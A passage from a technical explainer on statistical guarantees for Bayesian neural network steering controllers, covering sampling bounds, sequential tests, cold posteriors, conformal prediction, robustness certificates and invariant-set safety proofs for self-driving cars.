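The same limit holds for an estimate that is too low, so the probability of an error above θ in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2nθ²). If the engineer accepts a failure probability of γ, it is enough that

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Michelmore and colleagues call this a Chernoff bound. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) credits the version for yes-or-no variables to Okamoto, who proved it in 1959. The size of the network, the number of pixels and η do not appear in the bound.

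### Accuracy compared with the warning thresholds

With γ = 0.05, ln(2/γ) is 3.69, and the formula gives these errors:

| Weight samples | Largest error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 0.12 |
| 185 | 0.10 |
| 738 | 0.05 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The 2019 controller slowed the car and alerted the driver when decision confidence fell below 0.7, and it braked and handed over control below 0.6. With 128 samples, an estimate of 0.65 could reflect a true value anywhere from 0.53 to 0.77, so the correct response could be to brake, slow down or carry on. The bound requires at least 185 samples to rule out, with 95% confidence, braking on an image that needs no warning.

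The formula overstates the typical error because it has to hold for every possible η, but the exact binomial error probabilities are still high for small samples. If the true confidence is 0.7, which calls for no warning, 20 samples put the estimate below 0.6 in 11% of cases. At 10 frames per second, a stretch of road with that confidence would trigger the brakes about once a second. If the true confidence is 0.5, which calls for braking, 20 samples give no warning in 6% of cases.

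Budde and colleagues advise against using the bound to estimate probabilities because it requires too many samples. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly and has an equally strict guarantee. At 95% confidence, the interval needs at most 9,701 samples for an error of 0.01, compared with 18,445 for the bound, and roughly 400 for an error of 0.05, compared with 738. An engineer can also work out the interval's sample size in advance, so the bound has little advantage apart from being easy to calculate.

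### Every frame of an hour

The 5% failure probability applies to each image separately. An hour of driving at 10 frames per second produces 36,000 images, so with 738 samples per image, an average of up to 1,800 estimates an hour could be off by more than 0.05.

The union bound offers a way to cover the whole hour. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so it is enough to allow each frame a failure probability of 0.05/36,000:

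n > ln(2 × 36,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,840

The union bound applies even though neighbouring frames resemble each other, because it does not assume that failures are independent. The requirement on each frame is 36,000 times stricter, but the number of samples less than quadruples. Covering a hundred hours would take about 3,760 samples per frame.

Whether a car can draw 2,840 samples in a tenth of a second depends on which of the network's layers are Bayesian. The samples would take about a second at the speed that Grewal and colleagues measured for a PilotNet with dropout between all its layers. If only PilotNet's fully connected layers are Bayesian, 2,840 samples require about as many multiplications as 14 passes through the whole network, which is feasible.

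### Stopping early

Some images need fewer samples than the bound requires. If the first hundred samples all agree with the command, decision confidence is clearly high, and a sequential scheme stops sampling early on such evidence.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, had a strong reason to stop early. They estimated the probability, over weight samples, that some small change to an image would change a network's output. Checking this for a single sample meant running a verification algorithm or an attack on that network, and one image took about two minutes on average. They used a sharper inequality by Massart, in which the number of samples depends on the probability p being estimated. For p below one half it is

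n > (2 / 9θ²) · (3p + θ)(3(1 − p) − θ) · ln(2/γ)

and for larger p one replaces p by 1 − p. At p = 0.5 this is practically the same as the ordinary bound. For a decision confidence of 0.9 and an error of 0.05, it gives 305 samples instead of 738.

The formula depends on p, which is unknown. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, compute a confidence interval for p after every sample and put the end nearest one half into the formula. The interval has failure probability α, so they replace γ with γ − α. Sampling stops when the number of samples drawn reaches the number the formula requires. With θ and γ both at 0.075, Cardelli and colleagues needed at most 171 samples once the interval lay below 0.1, and 181 once it lay above 0.9, whereas the ordinary bound requires 292. Between about 0.23 and 0.79 the ordinary bound was better,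 so they switched to it.

Both of the 2019 driving thresholds fall in that middle range. For a true confidence of 0.65, Massart's formula would save only about 50 of the 738 samples, even if the engineer knew the value beforehand. Early stopping saves computation on easy images but almost none on images near a threshold, so the car's computer must still be fast enough to process all 738 samples. Michelmore and colleagues mention sequential schemes but prefer a fixed number of samples, which the controller can process in parallel.

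Repeatedly checking a confidence interval also makes it less reliable. A 95% interval is valid at a sample size fixed in advance, but a rule that stops when the interval looks good enough favors misleading runs. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. They prove that an ordinary interval, if rechecked indefinitely, can exclude the true value at some point with probability 1. Of the ten sequential tools that Budde and colleagues examined, only two used a sound method by default.

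Jegourel and colleagues' scheme rechecks its interval after every sample, but its proof assumes a fixed sample size. The objection therefore applies both to this scheme and to Cardelli and colleagues' version. The practical harm appears small. Over 200 runs per setting with Clopper–Pearson intervals, the estimate was accurate enough in at least 99% of runs, above the 95% target. With a cruder interval, the rate fell to 92.5% in one setting.

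Sampling in two batches avoids the problem. Suppose 100 samples all agree with the command. With a failure probability of 0.01, decision confidence is then above 0.948. For the remaining failure probability of 0.04, Massart's formula requires 200 fresh samples to reach an error of 0.05, for a total of 300. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals valid at all sample sizes at once, so a program can stop sampling at any time.

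A warning depends only on whether η is above or below the threshold, so η need not be estimated accurately. Budde and colleagues recommend the sequential probability ratio test for such questions. After each sample, the test updates the ratio of the probabilities of the results so far under the two hypotheses, and it stops when that ratio is high or low enough. To decide between a confidence of 0.7 and one of 0.6 with a 5% chance of error either way, it stops after 20 samples if they all agree with the command and after 11 if they all disagree. If the true confidence is 0.7 or 0.6, it takes about 120 samples on average. If the true confidence is between the two values, the test may give either answer, which is harmless if the car's only response in that range is to slow down.

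### Conditions on the samples

The second step of the derivation requires independent weight samples. Fresh dropout masks and fresh draws from a mean-field posterior meet this condition, but they must be drawn again for each image. If the controller drew 738 masks at the start and reused them, its commands would depend on those masks, and so would the images it receives later.

A stored Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain does not meet the independence condition, because each position starts from the previous one. If the X_i of neighbouring positions have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, 738 positions estimate the mean about as precisely as 39 independent samples. Picking stored positions at random makes the picks independent, but they estimate only the average over the stored set. With 100 stored samples, 100 passes, one per sample, give that average exactly, so 738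 random picks add nothing. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2014) develops sequential tests for dependent samples, with checks at stages that grow geometrically. Using such tests requires knowing how quickly the influence of the chain's starting point fades, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

A five-member ensemble does not meet the condition with any useful number of samples. Counting each member once gives, at best, five independent draws from the training procedure and an error of up to 0.61, and further draws only repeat the same networks.

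The controller must also fix the command before it starts counting. Suppose it picks the steering bin with the most votes and then uses the same 20 samples to measure agreement with that bin. If the true split is even between two bins, the winning bin's share averages 0.59, because the controller picks whichever bin happened to get more votes. To avoid this bias, the controller can choose the command with separate samples, or the engineer can apply the union bound to all the bins. With 20 bins, the union bound requires 1,337 samples for an error of 0.05.

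Finally, the bound covers only averages, so it does not extend to the third warning in the 2019 system, which slowed the car when mutual information exceeded 0.45. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the mean entropy of the samples. The second term is an average, so Hoeffding's more general inequality applies to it, and estimating it to within 0.05 nats with 20 bins takes about 6,600 samples. The inequality does not cover the first term, whose estimate is too low on average.

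Christensen and colleagues reduce the bias with the jackknife, which recomputes the entropy with each sample left out in turn and uses the change to extrapolate. In the two-bin case with confident, opposed samples and a true mutual information of 0.49, the corrected estimate from two samples is 0 if they agree and 0.99 if they differ. The average is exactly right, so the correction removes the bias at least in this case. Individual estimates still scatter widely, which matters for a single image, and 0.99 is above the highest value possible with two bins.

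### From an accurate estimate to a safe action

An accurate estimate of decision confidence is the start of an argument that the car's action is safe. The whole argument has five premises:

1. **Accurate estimate:** η̂ is close to the decision confidence under the approximate posterior.
2. **Faithful approximation:** the approximate posterior is close to the true one.
3. **Correct model and prior:** the true posterior describes what the data justify believing about steering.
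4. **Confidence tracks correctness:** when decision confidence is high, the command is usually right.
5. **Correctness implies safety:** a car that receives right commands stays safe.

The sampling bound guarantees that the estimate is within the chosen error of the true value, with at most the chosen probability of failure. It provides no evidence for anything else on the list.

### Whether the approximation is faithful

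Drawing more dropout masks brings the estimate closer to the average over all masks, which may be far from the average over the posterior. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted a wavy curve whose training data had a gap in the middle. A BNN sampled with a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. So did a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model with exact formulas for its uncertainty. The spread of the dropout network's predictions stayed nearly constant everywhere, whether it was trained on 15 points or 150.

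Cardelli and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that classified handwritten digits as ones or sevens. As they allowed larger changes to an image, the estimated robustness of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network changed gradually, while that of the dropout network jumped between 1 and 0, almost as if it had a single set of weights. A driving controller that behaved this way would report a decision confidence near 1 on most images, and the sampling bound would guarantee that estimate.

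*Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) argues that dropout is a legitimate variational method. Even so, it may not approximate the true posterior closely. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* calls dropout's posterior "essentially non-Bayesian".

A more modest defence of dropout is that it may rank images correctly by uncertainty even if the values are wrong. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that dropout's estimates of mutual information fall within a narrow range, and describes this as possibly adequate when only relative scores matter. An engineer could then set thresholds from the controller's own record. But if the spread is flat, as in the curve-fitting test, the ranking is poor too. Djupskås and colleagues used small networks and a fixed dropout rate, and they call for more experiments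 before anyone rejects the method. They also found that combining several separately trained dropout networks restored much of the missing uncertainty, though this means training and running an ensemble.

### Whether the model and prior are right

Even an exact posterior is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The main evidence against those assumptions is the cold posterior effect: BNNs often predict better when the posterior is raised to the power 1/T and rescaled, with a temperature T below 1. This concentrates the distribution and so deliberately understates uncertainty. If the model and prior were correct and inference exact, T = 1 should predict best.

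The choice of temperature can determine whether a car brakes. Suppose the steering output depends linearly on Gaussian weights and has a standard deviation of 4 degrees at T = 1. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, decision confidence is 0.38. At T = 1/4, the standard deviation falls to 2 degrees and decision confidence rises to 0.68. At T = 1/16, decision confidence is 0.95. The controller would brake at T = 1, slow down at T = 1/4 and carry on at T = 1/16, and the sampling bound would hold equally well at all three temperatures.

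*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that the cold posterior effect implies both misspecification and underfitting. It also offers the best defence of cooling, which is that a cooled posterior is the proper Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. This keeps the method Bayesian but requires accepting that the original assumptions were wrong.

The effect also appears in agents that learn to play simplified Atari games by trial and error. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that their performance rose as the temperature fell, and it treats misspecified priors as the problem to fix. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) give reason to doubt that a simple change of prior would help. They trained image classifiers with four families of prior at temperatures from 1 down to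 one ten-millionth. The prior family made little difference, but the inference method made a large one, and the effect was pronounced with mean-field inference. Some of the apparent evidence against the model and prior may therefore reflect errors in the approximation. They did not vary the scale of each prior or test the likelihood, so either could still contribute to the effect.

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature on held-out data. This is sensible for a driving controller too, but the justification for the resulting confidence then depends on the held-out images as well as Bayes' rule.

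### Whether confidence tracks correctness

Weight samples can agree on a wrong command because they are trained on the same recordings and, in the 2019 controllers, share the same early layers. The clearest case is the regression controller that averages left and right at an obstacle. Nearly all its samples steer straight ahead, so decision confidence is close to 1. Drawing more samples only makes the estimate of that confidence more precise.

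Defenders rely on empirical evidence from Grewal and colleagues, who tested dropout and ensembles on an existing dataset of over 70 simulated drives with more than 250 failures. Snow or darkness caused some of the failures, and artificial faults in the network caused others. Dropout and ensembles predicted most of the failures several seconds ahead, and detected 6 to 15% more than two earlier monitors. The best ensemble scored 94% on a measure that penalises missed failures more than false alarms.

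These results make the Bayesian premises less important. A measure that rises before failures is a useful warning whether or not it comes from a faithful posterior with the right prior, and Grewal and colleagues set their thresholds from normal driving without relying on either. But the evidence then applies only to conditions like those tested. It also concerns the variance of steering angles, so it supports decision confidence only indirectly. A guarantee about errors has to use recorded errors, as coverage guarantees do.

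### Whether correct commands are enough

A correct command for one image does not guarantee a safe drive. At 30 frames per second, a controller that makes a serious error on one image in 10,000 makes about two such errors in ten minutes. Many wrong commands are harmless, though, because the controller corrects them at the next image. Steering can also be correct while the car is going too fast for the bend, and the 2019 networks controlled only the steering angle.

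Michelmore and colleagues do not defend this premise. They state that evaluating uncertainty image by image cannot establish whether the decisions based on it are safe, and they estimate the safety of whole simulated drives separately, using the same bound with drives instead of weight samples. They claim that acting on decision confidence helps. In an unfamiliar obstacle test, the estimated probability of a safe drive rose from 0.00 to 0.90 when warnings could slow or stop the car. That result is for the complete system in one scenario, so it can be true even if several of the premises are false.

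## Guarantees about errors and about sets of inputs

The sampling bound limits the error in estimating decision confidence on one image, but it does not take the correct steering command into account. Three other guarantees cover more than this. Coverage is the share of images for which a predicted interval contains the true command. Probabilistic robustness is the probability, over weight samples, that a network gives a safe output for every input in a region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. Invariance means that a controlled car starting in a certain set of safe states never leaves that set.

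| Guarantee | What it covers | Source of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bound | One image | The draw of weight samples |
| Coverage | An average over images or drives | The draw of calibration data and new data |
| Probabilistic robustness | Every input in a region | The approximate posterior |
| Invariance | Every step of a drive | None, if its conditions hold |

### Calibration

A controller is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Its 90% intervals should contain the recorded steering on 90% of new images, and when it gives its most likely steering bin a probability of 0.8, that bin should be correct 80% of the time. Engineers check calibration on held-out images and often correct a mismatch by multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor.

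Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A controller that ignored the camera and always gave the range containing the middle 90% of recorded steering angles would be calibrated, but its intervals would be useless as warnings. Decision confidence is not meant to be calibrated. A command on which 70% of the weight samples agree may be right much more or much less than 70% of the time.

A correction factor fitted on a few hundred images can also be wrong by an unknown amount. Conformal prediction chooses the factor with a guarantee that holds for any number of images.

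### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, starts from a share α of images on which the engineer will tolerate a miss:

1. Train the controller, then take n images with recorded steering that training did not use.
2. For each of these calibration images, divide the steering error by the BNN's standard deviation σ for that image. The result is the image's score.
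3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. On a new image, output the predicted angle plus or minus qσ.

Suppose there are nine calibration images and α is 0.2. On one of them, the error is 0.9 degrees and σ is 0.5, so the score is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The nine sorted scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.0. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 1.8. On a straight road where the controller predicts 1 degree with σ = 0.5, the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 degrees. In a bend where it predicts 12 degrees with σ = 2, the interval runs from 8.4 to 15.6 degrees.

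The interval is guaranteed to contain the true command with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The interval contains the true command whenever that score is among the eight smallest, which happens with probability 0.8.

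This argument does not require the posterior to be correct. If mean-field inference makes every standard deviation ten times too small, the scores and q both become ten times larger, and the intervals stay the same. A poor approximation is a problem when it ranks images badly. If σ barely changes from image to image, as in the dropout test of Djupskås and colleagues, overall coverage still holds, but the intervals are too wide on easy roads and too narrow on hard ones.

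Driving data violate exchangeability because consecutive frames resemble one another. Ten thousand calibration frames from one sunny afternoon are closer to a single observation than to ten thousand. One remedy is to treat each drive as one unit and give it the largest score on any of its frames. With 99 calibration drives and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest of these scores. With probability at least 0.9, the interval then contains the true command on every frame of a new drive. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 drives, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999.

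In closed loop, the network drifts into positions that human drivers avoided, so human recordings do not include the correct steering command for them. The calibration drives therefore have to come from the network's own driving, and someone has to label the correct commands afterwards.

### Coverage is an average

Coverage of 90% is an average over all images, so the chance of a correct interval can differ between images. If nine images in ten show straight road, a controller can reach 90% with correct intervals on all of them and wrong intervals in every bend. Dividing by σ makes this less likely if σ rises in bends, but does not rule it out. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual image and keep its intervals usefully narrow. An engineer can guarantee coverage within bends and within straights by calibrating them separately, but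 has to define these groups in advance.

The interval can miss every time on one kind of input, such as the obstacle that human drivers pass on either side. There, the regression controller predicts 0 degrees with a standard deviation of about 0.3, while the true command is 10 degrees to one side. With q = 1.8, the interval extends only about half a degree either way. If obstacles make up 1% of the images, these misses fit easily within the tolerated 20%.

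A classifier can do better here. A common score is one minus the probability of the true bin, which makes the output the set of all bins whose averaged probability is high enough. At the obstacle, this set can contain a bin on the left and a bin on the right but none of the bins between them.

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With nine calibration images and α = 0.2, a controller's coverage varies across calibration sets with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.12. With 999 images, the standard deviation is about 0.013.

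### Coverage when conditions change

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) replaces exchangeability with a weaker assumption, that the mix of images may change as long as the correct steering for each image stays the same. The method weights each calibration score by how common its image is in the new conditions relative to the calibration conditions, then computes q from the weighted scores.

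Suppose 90 of 100 calibration images show dry roads and 10 show wet ones, while half of the images on a new route are wet. Each dry image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each wet one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so a wet calibration image counts as much as nine dry ones. The weighted scores are about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones. The calculation also includes the new image and treats its score as infinite. If that image is wet, it has 5/105 of the total weight, or 4.8%, so an interval with 96% coverage would have to include the whole steering range.

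The guarantee is exact only when the weights are exact. The weights are easy to estimate for two kinds of road, but for camera images the engineer usually has to train another network to distinguish old conditions from new ones. Weighting cannot correct for snow if the calibration set contains none. The guarantee also assumes that the right command for a given image stays the same, which is false when there is black ice that the camera cannot see.

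Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the data at all. Their method adjusts the tolerated miss rate after every image:

α_next = α_now + λ(α − miss)

Here α is the target, λ is a small step size, and "miss" is 1 if the last interval did not contain the true command and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the rate and widens the next interval. Over T images, the share of misses differs from the target by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(λT), where α₁ is the starting value of the rate. If α and α₁ are both 0.1 and λ is 0.005, the miss rate over ten minutes at 30 frames per second is guaranteed to be between 0.09 and 0.11. If snow began and every interval missed, the interval would grow to the whole steering range within 23 frames, or less than a second.

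This guarantee applies only to the long run. A method that gave the whole steering range on 90% of images and an empty interval on the rest would also satisfy it. The adjustment also requires the true command shortly after each image, which a car that steers itself doesn't have. Predictions of where other road users will be are easier to check, because a second later the car can observe where they went.

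That may explain why recent applications mostly concern tasks other than steering. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (2026) uses the method to find risky objects in camera images, and *SafePath* (2025) applies it to navigation by a language model. *When Environments Shift* (2026) covers motion planning among moving agents. It generates synthetic data that imitate the new conditions, calibrates on them, and allows for the remaining difference between synthetic and real data. In tests in the ORCA simulator, this approach maintained the guaranteed safety rate under several kinds of shift.

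A car that acts on its intervals can change the data. If it leaves more room because a pedestrian's path is uncertain, the pedestrian may walk differently from those in the calibration set. Calibrating once, on drives in which the car ignored its own uncertainty, is therefore not enough for a car that brakes because of it. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this change in the data endogenous distribution shift and proposes repeatedly calibrating and then adapting the controller. The paper gives conditions under which this process converges.

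### Probabilistic robustness

Coverage allows a certain share of errors anywhere. Probabilistic robustness allows none within a chosen region, for a measured share of the weight samples. For a region of inputs T and a set of safe outputs S, it is

P_safe(T, S) = probability, over weights w, that f_w(x) is in S for every x in T

For a steering network, T might contain all images that differ from a given one by at most 2/255 of full brightness in each pixel, and S might contain all angles within 2 degrees of the chosen command. If T contains only the original image, P_safe equals the decision confidence.

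*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) points out that, for a larger region, P_safe is at most the lowest decision confidence of any image in it. P_safe can be much lower. For example, if there are ten equally probable sets of weights and each fails on a different image in the region, decision confidence is at least 0.9 everywhere, but no set of weights is safe on the whole region, so P_safe is 0.

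A controller that averages its weight samples might still steer safely on all ten images. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) therefore also defines decision robustness, which requires the decision based on the average to stay safe throughout the region.

The sampling-based robustness estimates of Cardelli and colleagues have a small probability of being wrong. A certificate is a lower bound on P_safe without this chance of error, although it still applies to the approximate posterior rather than the exact one.

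### Adding up boxes of safe weights

The certificates of Wicker and colleagues come from a search among the weights:

1. Draw a weight sample and build a box around it by allowing each weight to vary by a fixed number of standard deviations.
2. Compute a range that contains the outputs of every network in the box on every input in the region.
3. If the whole range is safe, keep the box. Otherwise, discard it.
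4. Repeat, then add up the posterior probabilities of the kept boxes, counting any overlap only once.

The second step uses interval propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer. When a weight and its input both vary, the minimum and maximum of their product each occur at one of the four combinations of their limits.

Suppose a network has one weight w and its output is w × x. The posterior of w is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and outputs from 1 to 3 are safe. For the box of weights from 1.5 to 2.5, multiplying each endpoint by each input limit gives 1.35, 1.65, 2.25 and 2.75, which are all safe. This box holds 68% of the posterior probability. A second box from 2.5 to 2.7 is also safe and adds 8%, so P_safe is at least 0.76, compared with its exact value of 0.89.

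In a real network the gap can be far larger, because interval propagation ignores how units are related. If two units always have equal values between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval propagation gives a range from −1 to 1. Linear propagation bounds the units with linear functions instead of constants, which gives tighter ranges but took about five times as long in the 2020 tests.

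The number of weights is a bigger obstacle. With independent Gaussian weights, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for each weight, so it shrinks as weights are added. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) calculates that with 1,000 weights, a box extending three standard deviations either side of the mean holds less than 8% of the probability. For PilotNet's 250,000 weights, a box would need to extend about 4.7 standard deviations either side to hold half of it. A box that wide contains many more networks that could fail the check.

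Batten and colleagues start each box small, enlarge it until the check fails, and keep the last version that passed. Their better variant uses the network's gradient to extend the box further on the side where changing a weight makes the output safer.

### Network sizes and errors in the results

The 2020 tests included a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, with four inputs and one hidden layer of 512 units. Interval propagation took 26 to 136 seconds per property, and linear propagation took 139 to 723 seconds. Wicker and colleagues reported lower bounds from 0.97 to 0.9999 and claimed useful certificates for networks with over a million weights.

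Those probabilities are too high. Batten and colleagues found that the published code added each weight's probabilities over all the boxes and then multiplied the sums. It should have multiplied the weights' probabilities within each box and then added the results. Suppose there are two weights, one box where both lie below their means and another where both lie above. Each box has probability 1/4, so the total is 1/2, but the code would compute (1/2 + 1/2) × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1. The method is sound, and the error does not affect the running times.

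With the code corrected, Batten and colleagues compared fixed and growing boxes on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the average certified probability.

| Network | Change allowed per pixel | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer of 128 units | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| Digits, one hidden layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
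| Digits, two hidden layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Photographs, five fixed convolutional layers and three Bayesian layers | 0 | 22.0% | 35.6% |

Growing the boxes clearly helps, but the regions are tiny. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit camera can record, so the region around a digit contains no other image such a camera could produce. The network for photographs, which has fixed early layers and Bayesian late ones, most resembles the 2019 driving controllers, and its allowed change was zero. Its certificate therefore covers only the original image, for which counting weight samples gives a much closer estimate in a fraction of a second.

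The digit networks in the table also had narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.00001, so each was close to having a single set of weights. Two other networks with posteriors a hundred times broader reached 71.8% and 56.4%, but they had at most 150 units per layer.

In 2023 Wicker and colleagues added upper bounds, computed from boxes in which every network is unsafe. They divided the inputs of another aircraft system into 1.8 million regions and certified 74% as safe and about 21% as unsafe. This breakdown would be far more informative about a controller than its 92% accuracy, because it would show that many correct decisions were fragile.

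However, the reported settings are hard to reconcile with these results. The paper describes five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations, for networks with about 5,000 independent Gaussian weights. Even with 1,000 weights, one such box holds at most 0.0004% of the probability, so five could not certify a value above 0.98. The paper may misdescribe the settings, or the calculation may contain an error. Until somebody resolves this, the certified shares for Gaussian posteriors are doubtful. Certificates for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoid the problem because each box is a single stored sample, but they cover only the stored samples.

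### Whether a car could compute certificates while driving

Certifying camera images takes far too long to do while driving. In 2023, computing one bound for an aircraft network took 0.073 seconds with stored samples and 0.544 seconds with a Gaussian posterior, but these networks had only a handful of inputs. Certifying an image of a digit took 25 seconds on one processor core. A small colour image of a traffic sign took 34 seconds. In that time, a camera at 30 frames per second records about 1,000 more images and a car at 30 mph travels about 460 metres.

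The traffic-sign network had 471,000 weights and distinguished only two signs. With ordinary training, it classified 98% of test images correctly, but Wicker and colleagues could certify none of them. After training for robustness, they reported certificates for 54% of 250 images, but accuracy fell to 72%. They acknowledge that this is too low for deployment.

*BaB-prob* (2025) checks whether an ordinary network with fixed weights, rather than a Bayesian one, gives the same answer with at least 95% probability when random noise is added to the input. Even with fixed weights, the tests allowed up to 120 seconds per case.

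An engineer could compute certificates before deployment, but they would apply only to the regions tested. The aircraft system has so few inputs that 1.8 million regions cover every combination of their values. For a camera image, dividing each pixel's values into two ranges would give more regions than anyone could check.

### Certifying a sequence of predictions

A certificate for a single prediction does not cover a sequence of predictions. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability that a vehicle reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe area. The BNN predicts how the vehicle moves, and an ordinary network steers it. The inputs are quantities such as position and speed, not camera images.

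The calculation runs backwards in time over a grid of cells. At the last step, cells in the goal have the value 1 and all others 0. One step earlier, the method searches for boxes of weights with which every state in a cell moves to cells of at least a certain value, allowing for noise. If these boxes hold 95% of the probability and the cells they lead to have a value of at least 0.9, the earlier cell's value is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, before a small deduction for unusually large noise. Repeating this back to the start gives a lower bound on the probability of success for the whole journey.

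Losses compound, so a bound that loses 1% per step falls to 0.61 after 50 steps. For a simulated car among triangular obstacles, all 100 test drives succeeded, but the certified probability was 0.79. Retraining the steering network to raise the bound brought it to 0.86. The largest vehicle model, with 25 dimensions, was certified for only one step. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), an extended version, reports that certifying 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores.

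A more confident BNN can get a better certificate without being more accurate. In one environment of the extended study, variational inference gave an average bound of 0.40 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 0.21, although the vehicles succeeded about equally often in simulation. The variational model had 5 to 10 times less epistemic uncertainty, and variational methods tend to understate this uncertainty. Anyone who compares two controllers by their certificates could therefore choose the overconfident one.

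The method also assumes that the vehicle draws new weights at every step. Suppose half of the weight samples predict a drift of 1 cm to the left per step and half predict 1 cm to the right. With new weights at each step, the errors partly cancel, and the typical drift after 50 steps is 7 cm. A real car's dynamics are fixed, so if either half of the samples is right, the car drifts 50 cm. The certificate is valid for the model with redrawn weights, and the real car can be less safe than that model.

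### Keeping the controlled car in a safe set

Certificates for weights do not account for a controller's ability to compensate for a wrong prediction by acting cautiously. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) bases its guarantee on that ability. In the paper, a car follows a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Ordinary networks use the camera to estimate the car's angle to the lane, its distance from the lane's centre, and the gap to the vehicle ahead. These estimates can be badly wrong in fog.

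A BNN takes the estimates as input and predicts the true state. Each weight sample gives one possible state. The system picks the riskiest of these, and the controller acts as if it were the true one. If the camera networks estimate a gap of 20 metres and the BNN's samples give 14, 17, 21 and 23 metres, the controller brakes as it would for a gap of 14 metres.

The theorem concerns an invariant set, a set of safe states from each of which some command keeps the car inside the set. The car never leaves it if three conditions hold:

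- With perfect perception, the controller would keep the car in the set.
- A command that keeps the car in the set from a riskier state also does so from any less risky one.
- The true state is always among the candidates.

The proof is by induction over time steps. The true state is among the candidates, so the riskiest candidate is at least as risky as the true state. The controller's command is safe for that candidate and therefore for the true state, so the car is still in the set at the next step. The proof does not use probability, and the BNN's posterior does not have to be correct as long as its candidates include the true state.

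The condition on risk makes sense for braking, since braking hard enough for a gap of 14 metres is also enough for 20. It is doubtful for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane should steer right, but steering right is wrong near the right edge, even if the risk there is slightly lower. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error to satisfy the condition, but do not prove that it holds.

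They trained the BNN, which has three small hidden layers, on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from three hours of driving in the open-source simulator CARLA. On test data, the true state was among the candidates in 91.2% of cases. This presumably means that the true state lay within the range the samples spanned, since a finite list of samples almost never contains the exact distance.

The driving tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, for 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the camera networks alone, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction kept the nine safe and saved 33 of the 45. The saved drives took 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe by driving very slowly or stopping.

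Miao and colleagues found from the logs that the true state was outside the candidate set at some point in each of the 12 remaining failures, and they attribute the failures to these breaches. This is plausible, but breaches were probably common in the successful drives too. If each observation had an independent 8.8% chance of a breach, only 1% of drives would get through 50 observations without one. The real share of drives without a breach is higher because breaches cluster, but they do not report how often breaches occurred in the 33 saved scenarios.

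Failures also varied by controller. Nine of the 12 involved one controller, three involved another, and none involved the third, although all three used the same BNN on the same roads in the same weather. Some controllers may tolerate a missing true state better than others, or steer the car into fewer situations where the BNN fails. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so violating them does not always lead to a crash.

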